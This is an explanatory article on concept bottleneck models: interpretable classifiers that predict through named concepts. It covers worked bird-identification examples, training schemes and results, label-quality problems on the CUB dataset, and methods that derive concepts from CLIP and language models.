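# Models that predict through human-readable intermediate steps

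## What a readable intermediate step is

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of a bird species. Most current image classifiers are neural networks trained end to end, which means that engineers supply many pairs of an input x and its correct output y, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the correct ones. The engineers don't specify what the network should compute between x and y. It computes many intermediate numbers, but none has an agreed meaning, so a person can't read them to find out why the output was "goldfinch".

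Some models are designed to compute their output in two stages, y = f(g(x)), where g(x), the result of the first stage, is something a person can read. It may be a list of named properties and their values, a sentence describing an input picture, a short computer program, or a series of questions with their answers. The second stage, f, receives only g(x).

The list of named properties is the simplest case and the one researchers have studied most closely. A *concept* is a property with a human name, such as "yellow breast" or "bone spur", that a model estimates from its input. The *concept predictor* g maps the input to concept values, and the *label predictor* f maps those values to the output. Together they form a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), a name from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Usually g is still a deep neural network and only f is simple. *What's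 in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on such models, calls this selective interpretability, because a person can follow the reasoning from the concepts onward but not from pixels to concepts.

### Three concepts and two birds

Suppose a model uses three concepts to tell American goldfinches from yellow warblers, and we give it a photograph of a goldfinch. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

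| Concept | Predicted value | True value | Weight for goldfinch | Weight for warbler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow breast | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| black cap | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| cone-shaped bill | 0.6 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 |

The label predictor here is linear: it multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results, once per species.

- Goldfinch: (1 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.2) + (2.5 × 0.6) = 2.6
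- Warbler: (4 × 0.9) − (1 × 0.2) − (1 × 0.6) = 2.8

The model outputs the class with the higher score, "warbler", which is wrong. The table shows that the error comes from the concept predictor, which gave "black cap" only 0.2, perhaps because the bird's head was in shadow. If a birdwatcher replaces that 0.2 with 1, the goldfinch score rises by 0.8 to 3.4, the warbler score falls by 0.8 to 2.0, and the output becomes "goldfinch". Researchers call such a replacement an *intervention*.

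*Task accuracy* is how often the final output is right over a set of test inputs, and *concept accuracy* is how often the predicted concepts are right. If any value above 0.5 counts as a yes, the model got two of the three concepts right on this photograph but got the species wrong.

The example passes on *soft* concepts, meaning probabilities or scores. A model can instead pass on *hard* concepts, each a plain yes or no. Rounding the three values gives 1, 0 and 1, and the scores become 3.5 for the goldfinch and 3 for the warbler. The output is now correct, but only because rounding raised the bill value from 0.6 to 1, and "black cap" is still wrong. Soft values often help by preserving the concept predictor's uncertainty, but their decimals can also carry information unrelated to the concept.

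### What the concepts leave out

Both of these species have yellow breasts. If "yellow breast" were the only concept, no label predictor could reliably separate them, because both birds would get the same hard yes. *Completeness* is the degree to which the concept set contains everything in the input that helps to predict the output. Knab and colleagues write the ideal case as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that once the concepts c are known, the input x holds no further information about the output y. This is rarely possible with photographs. When the concepts are incomplete, either the bottleneck blocks the missing information and accuracy drops, or that information passes through in the concept values.

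One way to check whether a list of concepts is complete is to train a label predictor on the true concept values and see how far it falls short of perfect accuracy. However, it can also fall short because the label predictor is too weak. For example, a task might have two concepts, with "yes" as the right output when exactly one of them is present. The concepts fully determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can compute it. Debot and Marra (2025) use this case in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* to show that a simple label predictor may need input besides the concepts even when the list is complete.

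That outside help is a *side channel*, a path from input to output that bypasses the named concepts. The model becomes y = f(c, z), where z is a set of additional, unnamed numbers also computed from x. Accuracy usually recovers, but Debot and Marra point out that the result can be misleading. If f is linear and z is a single number that encodes the species, f can put all its weight on z. Every weight can then be inspected, but the prediction doesn't depend on the concepts. Conversely, if z is empty and f is a neural network, the output depends only on the concepts, but in a way nobody can follow. A model can therefore have either a readable representation or a readable function without the other.

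They measure reliance on the side channel by replacing z with a value that does not depend on the input and counting the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same. A share of 100% means the side channel never changed a decision.

### Explaining a model after training

More commonly, practitioners leave the end-to-end model as it is and explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. They may fit a second, simpler model to the first model's outputs, or draw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

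*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the standard case against relying on post-hoc explanations for such decisions. If a post-hoc explanation always matched the original model, it could replace the model. Any explanation worth keeping alongside the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a user can't tell which.

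Matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain how it works either. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates whether a person will be arrested again after release. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. She does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that the stand-in cannot show whether it does. She also argues that saliency maps leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses that part.

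Rudin would rather have models that "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". Her example is a three-rule model that predicts re-arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggested a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

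All of this depends on such models existing. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and her best evidence comes from tables of data whose columns are already meaningful. When she worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She also makes a theoretical argument about what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best. Because data are finite, this set may contain many quite different models, and if it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a plausibility argument, as she acknowledges, and it doesn't help find the simple model, which can be a hard computational problem.

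Others doubt that it carries over to every field. The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many interesting real-world problems. It cites an argument from clinical medicine that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of data in mind. A column headed "prior offences" has a meaning before a model uses it, but a pixel does not, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her example for images is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and it was approximately as accurate as the black box it was based on.

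A concept bottleneck can be seen as an attempt to convert images into the kind of data for which Rudin's case is strongest. The concept predictor turns a photograph into a short table with meaningful columns, and a simple model makes its prediction from that table. But a deep network fills in the table, so Rudin's guarantee covers only the simple model. She mentions a chest x-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment. A concept predictor for "fluid in the lung" could pick up on the same word, and the reader would see a high value for fluid with nothing to show where it came from.

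### Attributes before 2020

Computer-vision researchers were building models of this kind more than a decade before the name existed, and they called the concepts attributes. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits such as "smiling", "gray hair" and "round jaw", and paid online workers less than $5,000 for over 125,000 labels. A final classifier then compared the trait values of two faces to decide whether the photographs showed the same person. This method reached 83.62% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of real-world photographs, with an error rate almost a quarter lower than that of the previous best method.

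Kumar and colleagues suspected that many cues to identity are hard to describe concisely, so they also built classifiers that judge how closely a facial feature, such as the nose or mouth, resembles that of a particular reference person. Adding these raised accuracy to 85.29%, which suggests that the 65 attributes were incomplete, though the gain is about the size of the reported uncertainty. The final classifier also received six extra values, including head pose and measures based on image and file size, which would now be called a small side channel.

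Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which a system had no training images, which an ordinary end-to-end classifier could not do. They took a table from psychology that rates how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal, and collected over 30,000 photographs of those animals. The system learns to detect the attributes from photographs of some of the animals. It can then recognise an animal it was not trained on by comparing the attributes it detects with that animal's row in the table.

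Deep networks soon overtook attribute systems wherever training images were plentiful, though attributes kept their appeal where examples were scarce. In 2014, *DeepFace*, by Taigman and colleagues, reported 97.35% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, close to the 97.53% that Kumar and colleagues had measured for people looking at tightly cropped faces. *Introduction to Visual Attributes*, by Feris, Lampert and Parikh, describes deep networks as the field's main tool by then and adds that current methods often need thousands of annotated examples for each new category.

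Koh and colleagues trace the "perceived tradeoff" between accuracy and concept-based interpretability to this defeat. The defeat is weak evidence for a tradeoff, because DeepFace learned from four million labelled faces, while the attribute classifiers of 2009 used hand-designed features such as edge directions and typically had about a thousand labelled examples each. The gap between the two systems therefore reflects better networks and far more data as well as the effect of the readable step. A fair test would compare a deep network with a concept layer to the same network without one.

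### Three questions about faithfulness

A bottleneck may explain nothing even if it doesn't reduce accuracy. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the readable stage gives the actual basis for the output rather than a plausible account of it. A CBM without a side channel seems faithful by construction, since its output depends only on the concept values. But the label predictor receives a number, which people have labeled "black cap". Whether "goldfinch, because of the black cap" is a faithful explanation depends on the answers to three separate questions.

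**Does each concept track what it names?** The value for "black cap" should be high when the bird has a black cap and low otherwise. High concept accuracy is evidence of this, but only for inputs like those in the test set. If black caps and cone-shaped bills nearly always occur together in the test set, a detector of cone-shaped bills will also score well on "black cap".

A concept's value can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the value for "yellow breast" is always close to 0.93 on warblers and 0.88 on goldfinches. Both count as a correct yes, so concept accuracy is perfect, but a sufficiently flexible label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats accurate detection and freedom from leakage as joint conditions for a faithful explanation.

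**The output should respond to the concept in the right way.** In the worked example, raising "black cap" raised the goldfinch's score and lowered the warbler's, as a birdwatcher would expect. If both weights for "black cap" had been zero, the concept would have played no part in the decision, even if it was accurate and free of leakage. A side channel can also keep the output from responding because, as Koh and colleagues observe, the direct path from x to y may already contain the information that someone is trying to correct.

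The same questions apply when the readable stage is a caption or a program. A caption can misdescribe the picture, its wording can hint at the answer, and the final stage may not use it. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, editing the score for "yellow breast" may shift the output in the expected direction, even though on ordinary photographs the model distinguished the species by the score's second decimal place.

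## Training a model to predict concepts first

By 2020 several groups had built human-readable steps into deep networks for particular tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease. Koh and colleagues proposed a method for turning any end-to-end network into a concept bottleneck model, and compared ways of training such models.

Engineers resize one of the network's layers so that it has one unit (one output number) per concept. The layers up to that point become the concept predictor g, and the layers after it become the label predictor f. To make each unit represent its concept, the engineers also add a *concept loss*, a penalty that grows as the unit's value moves away from the concept's true label. Every training example must come with a list of concept labels c as well as an output y. After training, the model needs only the input to make a prediction.

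### Independent, sequential and joint training

L_Y is the penalty for a wrong output, and L_C is the penalty for a wrong concept value. The index i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts. Koh and colleagues tested three training schemes.

- *Independent* training chooses g to minimise Σᵢⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) and, separately, chooses f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).
- *Sequential* training chooses g in the same way, then chooses f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) while g stays fixed.
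- *Joint* training chooses f and g together to minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)], where the positive number λ sets the weight of the concept loss.

Independent training fits f only to true concept values. It learns to recognize a goldfinch from birds whose "black cap" value is exactly 1, but in use it might receive 0.2 from g. Sequential training fits f to g's predictions instead, so f can learn to give less weight to concepts that g predicts badly. Only joint training uses the output loss to update g, and this can cause leakage. If a small difference in a concept's value helps f separate two species, training will widen that difference until the concept loss outweighs the gain.

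As λ approaches zero, joint training turns into ordinary end-to-end training, and as λ grows, it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues picked the value that gave the best task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high, which was 1 for their x-ray task and 0.01 for birds. Although 0.01 is small, the bird task has 112 concepts, so their losses have a combined weight of 1.12, about the same as the species loss. A λ of 0.01 was too low for the x-ray task, which has only 10 concepts. The concept values drifted so far from their labels that replacing them with the true ones slightly raised the error.

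For a yes-or-no concept, g produces a *logit*, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) converts it to a probability. The model can pass either number to f. Koh and colleagues passed logits in the sequential and joint bird models. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds with logits and 22.4% with probabilities. The researchers suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder because it squashes large values together. For example, logits of 3 and 6 become 0.95 and 0.998. But a logit has no natural value for "yes", so anyone correcting one has to pick a number by convention, and corrections worked better in the model that used probabilities.

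### Results on knee x-rays and birds

The x-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. No patient appears in both the training and the test set. The output is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a severity scale that radiologists assign. Koh and colleagues merged its two lowest levels, leaving grades 0 to 3. They started with 18 clinical features and dropped 8 that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The other 10 became the concepts, which describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and sclerosis (hardened bone) in particular parts of the knee. Radiologists use such features to assign the grade, so this concept list should be close to complete.

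For birds, Koh and colleagues used CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph had labels for 312 attributes from a single crowdworker, and the labels were noisy. They therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", all of them got it. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. In the bird model, f is a single linear layer, as in the goldfinch example, and in the x-ray model it is a small neural network.

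The table gives the errors on test images. The x-ray errors are root-mean-square errors, in grades for the output and in standard deviations for the concepts. The bird errors are the fraction of wrong answers.

| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts | Species, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.482 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.496 |
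| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.482 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) | 0.627 |
| Multitask | 0.425 | – | 0.162 | – | – |

Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models as competitive with standard ones. This is fair for x-rays, where the joint model beats the standard model by more than the variation between training runs, but slightly overstated for birds, where even the best bottleneck model has an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard model's.

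The network in the multitask row learns to predict the concepts as a side task, but its output doesn't pass through them, so it benefits from the concept labels without the restriction of the bottleneck. On x-rays it achieves about two-thirds of the joint model's improvement over the standard model, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the extra labels. On birds it beats the joint model by 3.7 points, which is arguably the better estimate of how much the bottleneck hurts performance, since both models learned from the same labels.

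The x-ray labels may also make the bottleneck look better than it is. Radiologists had recorded most of the concepts only for participants who reached at least grade 2 in one knee at some visit, and the researchers set those concepts to zero for everyone else. A row of zeros can therefore mean that the patient never had significant arthritis, which makes the grade easier to predict from the concepts than it would be if radiologists had recorded them for every knee.

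Koh and colleagues tested whether the same concepts could be recovered from an ordinary network after training. They used *linear probes*, which fit a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers to each concept label. The probes did clearly worse than the bottleneck on both tasks. On x-rays, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72 for the probe and 0.84 for the bottleneck. On birds, the F1 score, which balances missed concepts against false alarms, was 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the bottleneck. This isn't surprising, because a probe can only reweight features that the network learned for another purpose, while the bottleneck's whole first stage trains on the concepts. Practitioners who already know which concepts matter therefore have a good reason to train on them from the start.

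**Data efficiency.** The sequential model, trained on about a quarter of the x-rays, matched a standard model trained on all of them. But each of its x-rays carried ten concept labels as well as the grade, so it used more labels in total. Koh and colleagues argue that this can be worthwhile in medicine, where a new example may require an invasive procedure but a doctor already looking at an image can add annotations with little extra work. Their bound for linear regression also favours bottlenecks when the concepts are few and less noisy than the output. On birds, the joint model was only slightly ahead of the standard one when data were scarce.

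**Shuffled backgrounds.** A classifier can learn to recognise a bird by its surroundings. To test this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, so that all robins might appear against the sky. In the test set they shuffled the pairings, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead. The standard model's error was 0.627 and the joint model's was 0.482, so the joint model was more robust but still got nearly half of the birds wrong. Koh and colleagues explain the gap by noting that many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the model sees it against many backgrounds during training and the background is a poor guide to it. The ten-species rule helps by ensuring that each concept occurs with at least ten backgrounds. They call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a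 model more robust.

### Labels shared by a whole species

The majority vote on CUB removes a lot of noise, but the resulting labels no longer describe individual photographs. Female American goldfinches have no black cap, but if most of the goldfinch photographs show males in breeding plumage, the vote labels every female as having one. A bird photographed from the front gets the same tail labels as one of the same species photographed from behind. Koh and colleagues acknowledge both problems and consider the approximation mostly accurate. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) agrees that the vote improves overall performance, but warns that it can harm fairness.

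*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the voted labels with the original annotations of the photographs. The two agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on 84% of the pairs where the annotator was most certain. Yet concept bottlenecks routinely score 95% or more against the voted labels. A model can do this without detecting any of the concepts. If it recognises the species, it can in effect look up that species' list and get every concept right. It then infers the black cap from having identified a goldfinch, although its explanation presents the black cap as a reason for the identification.

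Saralajew and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, which the vote corrects, so a model that identified every visible feature correctly might agree with the voted labels more often than the annotators did. The team's other results still suggest that the model relies heavily on species cues. When the team trained a joint CBM on the per-image labels instead, the model's concept accuracy fell from 94.8% to 80.2% and its species accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2%.

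They also trained classifiers on the true per-image concepts without the photographs, and the best one identified the species of 37.5% of the birds. Noise in the annotations lowers this figure, so they treat it as a reference point rather than an upper limit. The result does show that the completeness of CUB's concept list depends on which labels are used. With the voted labels, the 112 concepts determine the species perfectly, so later researchers often treat CUB's concept set as complete.

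In a further experiment, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept value from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which let them see what part of the bird the value came from. With voted labels, the patch was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. Voted labels are the same for all birds of a species, and the head is good evidence of the species, so a model can predict wing and tail labels from the head.

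Joint training, which adds the species loss, lowered the same patch-based model's concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, while the share of species that a linear classifier could recover from its concept values rose from 43% to 55%. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, joint training did not reduce concept accuracy on birds, probably because their network took the whole bird as input. With voted labels, learning to recognise the species then reduces both losses, so they don't conflict.

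### Concept values with a measure of uncertainty

A bottleneck trained on voted labels may still confidently predict that a goldfinch's tail concepts are present when the tail is outside the frame. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted the model to report a second number measuring how far each concept prediction can be trusted.

Their model represents each concept as a normal distribution in a space of several dimensions. The network predicts the distribution's mean and its variance in each dimension from the photograph. The space also contains two learned anchor points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". To get the concept's probability, the model draws points z from the distribution and averages σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)) over them, where a is a learned positive constant. A point nearer to z⁺ than to z⁻ gives a value above one half. The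 uncertainty is the geometric mean of the variances, so a concept can have both a high probability and a high uncertainty.

The second stage, the label predictor, also changes. It takes the sampled points themselves, joins them into one long vector, projects that vector into another space and chooses the species whose anchor is closest. It therefore receives several numbers for each concept, as in the concept embedding model, a related design that gives every concept a vector. Kim and colleagues train the two stages one after the other. While training the label predictor, they sometimes replace a sampled point with the anchor for the true concept label, so that the predictor learns less from wrongly predicted concepts.

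The evidence is mixed on whether the uncertainty is reliable. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), which reviews the method, uncertainty rises when something obscures the relevant part of the image, and higher uncertainty goes with lower concept and class accuracy. However, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that on randomly chosen test images, the model often gave low uncertainty to concepts that were visually unclear. Those images are only illustrations, but they suggest that low uncertainty does not guarantee that the concept is visible.

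Researchers can also put annotators' uncertainty into the training labels. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) covers models that learn from concept labels that are probabilities rather than yes or no. An annotator who can barely see the tail could then record a probability of 0.6.

### Concepts that depend on one another

In a standard bottleneck, correcting one concept doesn't update the others. If someone sets a bird's main colour to yellow, the predicted value for "yellow crown" doesn't change. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the network predict a joint distribution over all the concept logits. For each photograph, the network outputs a mean μ for every logit and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of logits varies together. The model draws a set of logits from this distribution,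 converts them to probabilities, draws a yes or no for each concept and passes these hard values to a linear label predictor. It repeats this many times and averages the outputs. Because the label predictor receives only hard values, it can't exploit differences between one confident yes and another.

When a person corrects some concepts, the standard formula for conditioning a normal distribution updates the rest. If s stands for the corrected concepts, r for the others and η′ for the new logits, the mean of the others becomes μ_r + Σ_rs Σ_ss⁻¹(η′ − μ_s). To use made-up numbers for the goldfinch, suppose the logits are −1.4 for "black cap" (a probability of 0.2) and 0.4 for "cone-shaped bill" (0.6), each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. A birdwatcher says that the cap is black. The method moves a corrected logit as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which here is about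 2.6, so "black cap" rises to 1.2. "Cone-shaped bill" moves half as far, to 1.7, and its probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.85.

Before any corrections, the covariance makes little difference to accuracy. On CUB, the stochastic model's species accuracy was 69.9%, against 67.7% for a hard bottleneck without the covariance, and its concept accuracy was 95.2%, against 95.0%. Its concept probabilities were better calibrated, meaning that they matched observed frequencies more closely. An earlier design by Havasi and colleagues, which predicts each concept from the input and all the previous concepts, takes about 15 times as long to evaluate. The stochastic model's main drawback is memory use, which grows with the square of the number of concepts. For 112 concepts, the covariance matrix has 6,328 distinct entries.

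The voted labels on CUB make these dependencies harder to interpret. Every goldfinch in the training data is labeled as having both a black cap and a cone-shaped bill, even if neither is visible. A learned link between the two may therefore reflect which species are in the dataset more than which features appear together in photographs.

*Energy-based* models drop the one-way computation from input to concepts to output. An energy is a score that is low when things fit together. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, train three networks that score how well the input fits the class, how well the input fits the concepts, and how well the concepts fit the class. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and class that minimise

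E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y).

It starts from provisional values between 0 and 1, adjusts them step by step to lower the total, and rounds them at the end. The class and the concepts now influence each other. Strong evidence for a Kentucky warbler can raise the value for "black crown", and correcting one concept can change the class and the other concepts.

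On CUB, this model got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of photographs, compared with 39.6% for the concept embedding model and 36.4% for a standard CBM. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model captures how concepts interact. But the voted labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a model that can adjust its concepts to fit its predicted class will often get all of them right. The result would look much the same if the model were identifying the species first and then filling in the concepts.

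The term E_class(x, y) is also a side channel, and its effect is visible in Xu and colleagues' results. Correcting concepts improved class accuracy less in their model than in a standard CBM or a concept embedding model. They attribute the difference to the strict bottlenecks of the other two models.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to make a side channel respond to corrections. They add unnamed variables, usually 20, to the joint distribution of the stochastic model, so that correcting "black cap" also updates any unnamed variable that varies with it. An extra loss term trains the model to give the right output after every concept is replaced with its true value. The method requires the unnamed variables to depend moderately on the concepts, because a correction would not change variables that were independent of them,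 and variables that depended on them too strongly would only repeat the same information.

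## Where the concepts come from

The training schemes of Koh and colleagues need a label for every concept on every training image, and few datasets have such labels. To avoid labeling by hand, researchers need another source for both the list of concepts and the values that teach the concept predictor which images show each concept. Since 2022, they have taken the list from other datasets, language models and the internal features of trained networks, and the values from small sets of example images, vision-language models and object detectors.

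Much of this work relies on CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a phrase into two vectors with the same number of entries. Training on captioned images moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together, so their dot product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how well the phrase fits the picture. CLIP returns a score for any phrase, including one that describes nothing visible.

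### Concept directions in a finished network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a network that someone has already trained. It turns an image x into a feature vector f(x), from which its final layer would normally compute the output. For each concept, they run 50 pairs of images through the network, one image in each pair with the concept and one without. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of feature vectors. The vector cᵢ at right angles to that boundary is the concept's direction, and a new image's value for the concept is

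f(x) · cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖².

For example, if the feature vector is (3, 1) and the direction is (2, 0), the value is 6/4 = 1.5. These values go into a new label predictor, a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights so that most end up at zero. The resulting bottleneck model needs no concept labels for its training images, because the 50 pairs can come from another dataset. For a skin-cancer classifier, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts from a separate dermatology collection. The model's largest weights for malignant lesions were on "blue whitish veils", "atypical pigment networks" and "irregular streaks", which agrees with dermatologists' findings.

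Koh and colleagues had objected that finding a concept in a finished network doesn't let anyone correct it, because nobody knows how to change the network's activations so that only that concept changes. A post-hoc bottleneck avoids this problem by sending the prediction through the concept values, which a person can overwrite. Its concept directions are still linear probes, so it has the lower concept accuracy that Koh and colleagues measured with such probes. A direction learned from 50 pairs also captures whatever else distinguishes the two groups. In one dataset of everyday scenes, wine glasses often appear with dining tables, so a "wine glass" direction learned from those photographs could partly detect tables. Directions can also overlap, so that a single change in the features raises several concept values at once.

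CLIP can replace the example images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues look up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers", and use CLIP's text vector for each concept they find as that concept's direction. This only works if the network is CLIP's own image encoder, because other networks' features are not comparable with CLIP's text vectors. They warn that CLIP represents everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" well, but specialised ones such as "blue whitish veils" less reliably.

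### Lists from a language model, scores from CLIP

ConceptNet covers specialised subjects poorly. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask the language model GPT-3 instead. Their method needs only the class names, the training images with their class labels, and a trained network of any kind. For each class, they ask for the features that matter most for recognising it, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then remove

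- phrases longer than 30 characters;
- phrases too similar to a class name, so that the model can't explain "cat" by "cat";
- near-duplicates of other phrases;
- phrases with low CLIP scores even on the training images that fit them best.

After training, a last filter removes concepts the network could not learn. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the filters cut the list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380.

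The concept predictor is a single linear layer on top of the network's features. To train it, Oikarinen and colleagues compute the CLIP score of every training image for every concept. For concept i, let p be the list of its CLIP scores across the images and q the list of the layer's outputs for that concept, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

sim(p, q) = (p³ · q³) / (‖p³‖ ‖q³‖),

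where each entry is cubed separately. Cubing gives most of the influence to the images that fit the concept best: an entry of 3 becomes 27, while an entry of 1 stays at 1. The last filter drops any concept whose similarity is below 0.45 on held-out images. A sparse linear label predictor with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class completes the model.

CLIP therefore guides the training, and the finished model runs without it. But the last two filters also rely on CLIP's scores, so if CLIP scores a concept highly for the wrong reason, the concept passes both filters and the network learns the mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues show a photograph of a strainer that their model called a "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, because the value for the concept "a hat" was 2.70. Setting that value to 0 corrected the answer. They also found gaps in the concept list, for instance where two species of snake differ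 in a fine pattern that is hard to describe.

The filter on class names can miss synonyms. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a label-free model on ImageNet and gave it a photograph of a bridegroom. The model used the concepts "a wedding", "waiting at the altar" and "groom".

Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using the method on medical images when human concept labels exist, because CLIP performs worse on medical images. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the procedure to chest x-rays by replacing CLIP with CXR-CLIP, a version trained on medical images, and GPT-3 with GPT-4o. A clustering algorithm then divides each concept's scores into two groups, labeled "yes" and "no". This produces labels without an expert, but the algorithm creates two groups even if the concept is present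 in all the x-rays or in none. An earlier filter removes concepts that score low on every training image, which should eliminate some of the absent ones.

### LaBo's selection rule

A language model can easily produce more phrases than a bottleneck needs. LaBo, the method that Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) present in *Language in a Bottle*, generates 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, splits them into short phrases with a second language model, and deletes the class names. From the candidates S_y for class y, it selects a set C_y of (by default) 50 concepts that maximises

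F(C_y) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(s, c).

The first sum runs over the chosen concepts c. The second runs over all candidates s, and the maximum picks out the chosen concept most similar to s. The constants α and β set the balance between the two terms.

D(c) is the *discriminability* of a concept. To compute it, Yang and colleagues average the concept's CLIP score over each class's training images, then divide each average by the sum across classes to get that class's share p. Then D(c) = Σ p log p, which is 0 when one class has the whole share and falls as the shares become more equal. In a made-up example with two classes, goldfinches and warblers, "yellow breast" has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, so D is −0.69. "Black cap" has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so D is −0.33 and it scores higher under the rule.

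The second term is *coverage*, which is high when every candidate concept has a close match among the chosen ones. The function φ measures closeness as the cosine similarity between the CLIP text vectors of two phrases. Once "black cap" is in the set, "black crown" adds little, while "cone-shaped bill" adds more. Because returns diminish as the set grows, a greedy procedure that adds whichever concept raises F the most at each step works well.

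LaBo uses the CLIP score between the image and a concept's phrase as the concept's value, so it trains only the label predictor, not a concept predictor. The label predictor's weights start higher for concepts that GPT-3 proposed for the class, which helps when there are few training images. The rule for selecting concepts also matters most when there are few training images. With all the training data, selecting concepts by this rule gave an accuracy less than one percentage point higher than picking them at random from the same candidates.

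The rule has no term for whether a concept is visible. It gives higher scores to phrases that CLIP associates with few classes, for whatever reason. Yang and colleagues also report that the rule favours specific phrases, which CLIP matches to images less reliably than randomly chosen phrases.

### Facts that no photograph shows

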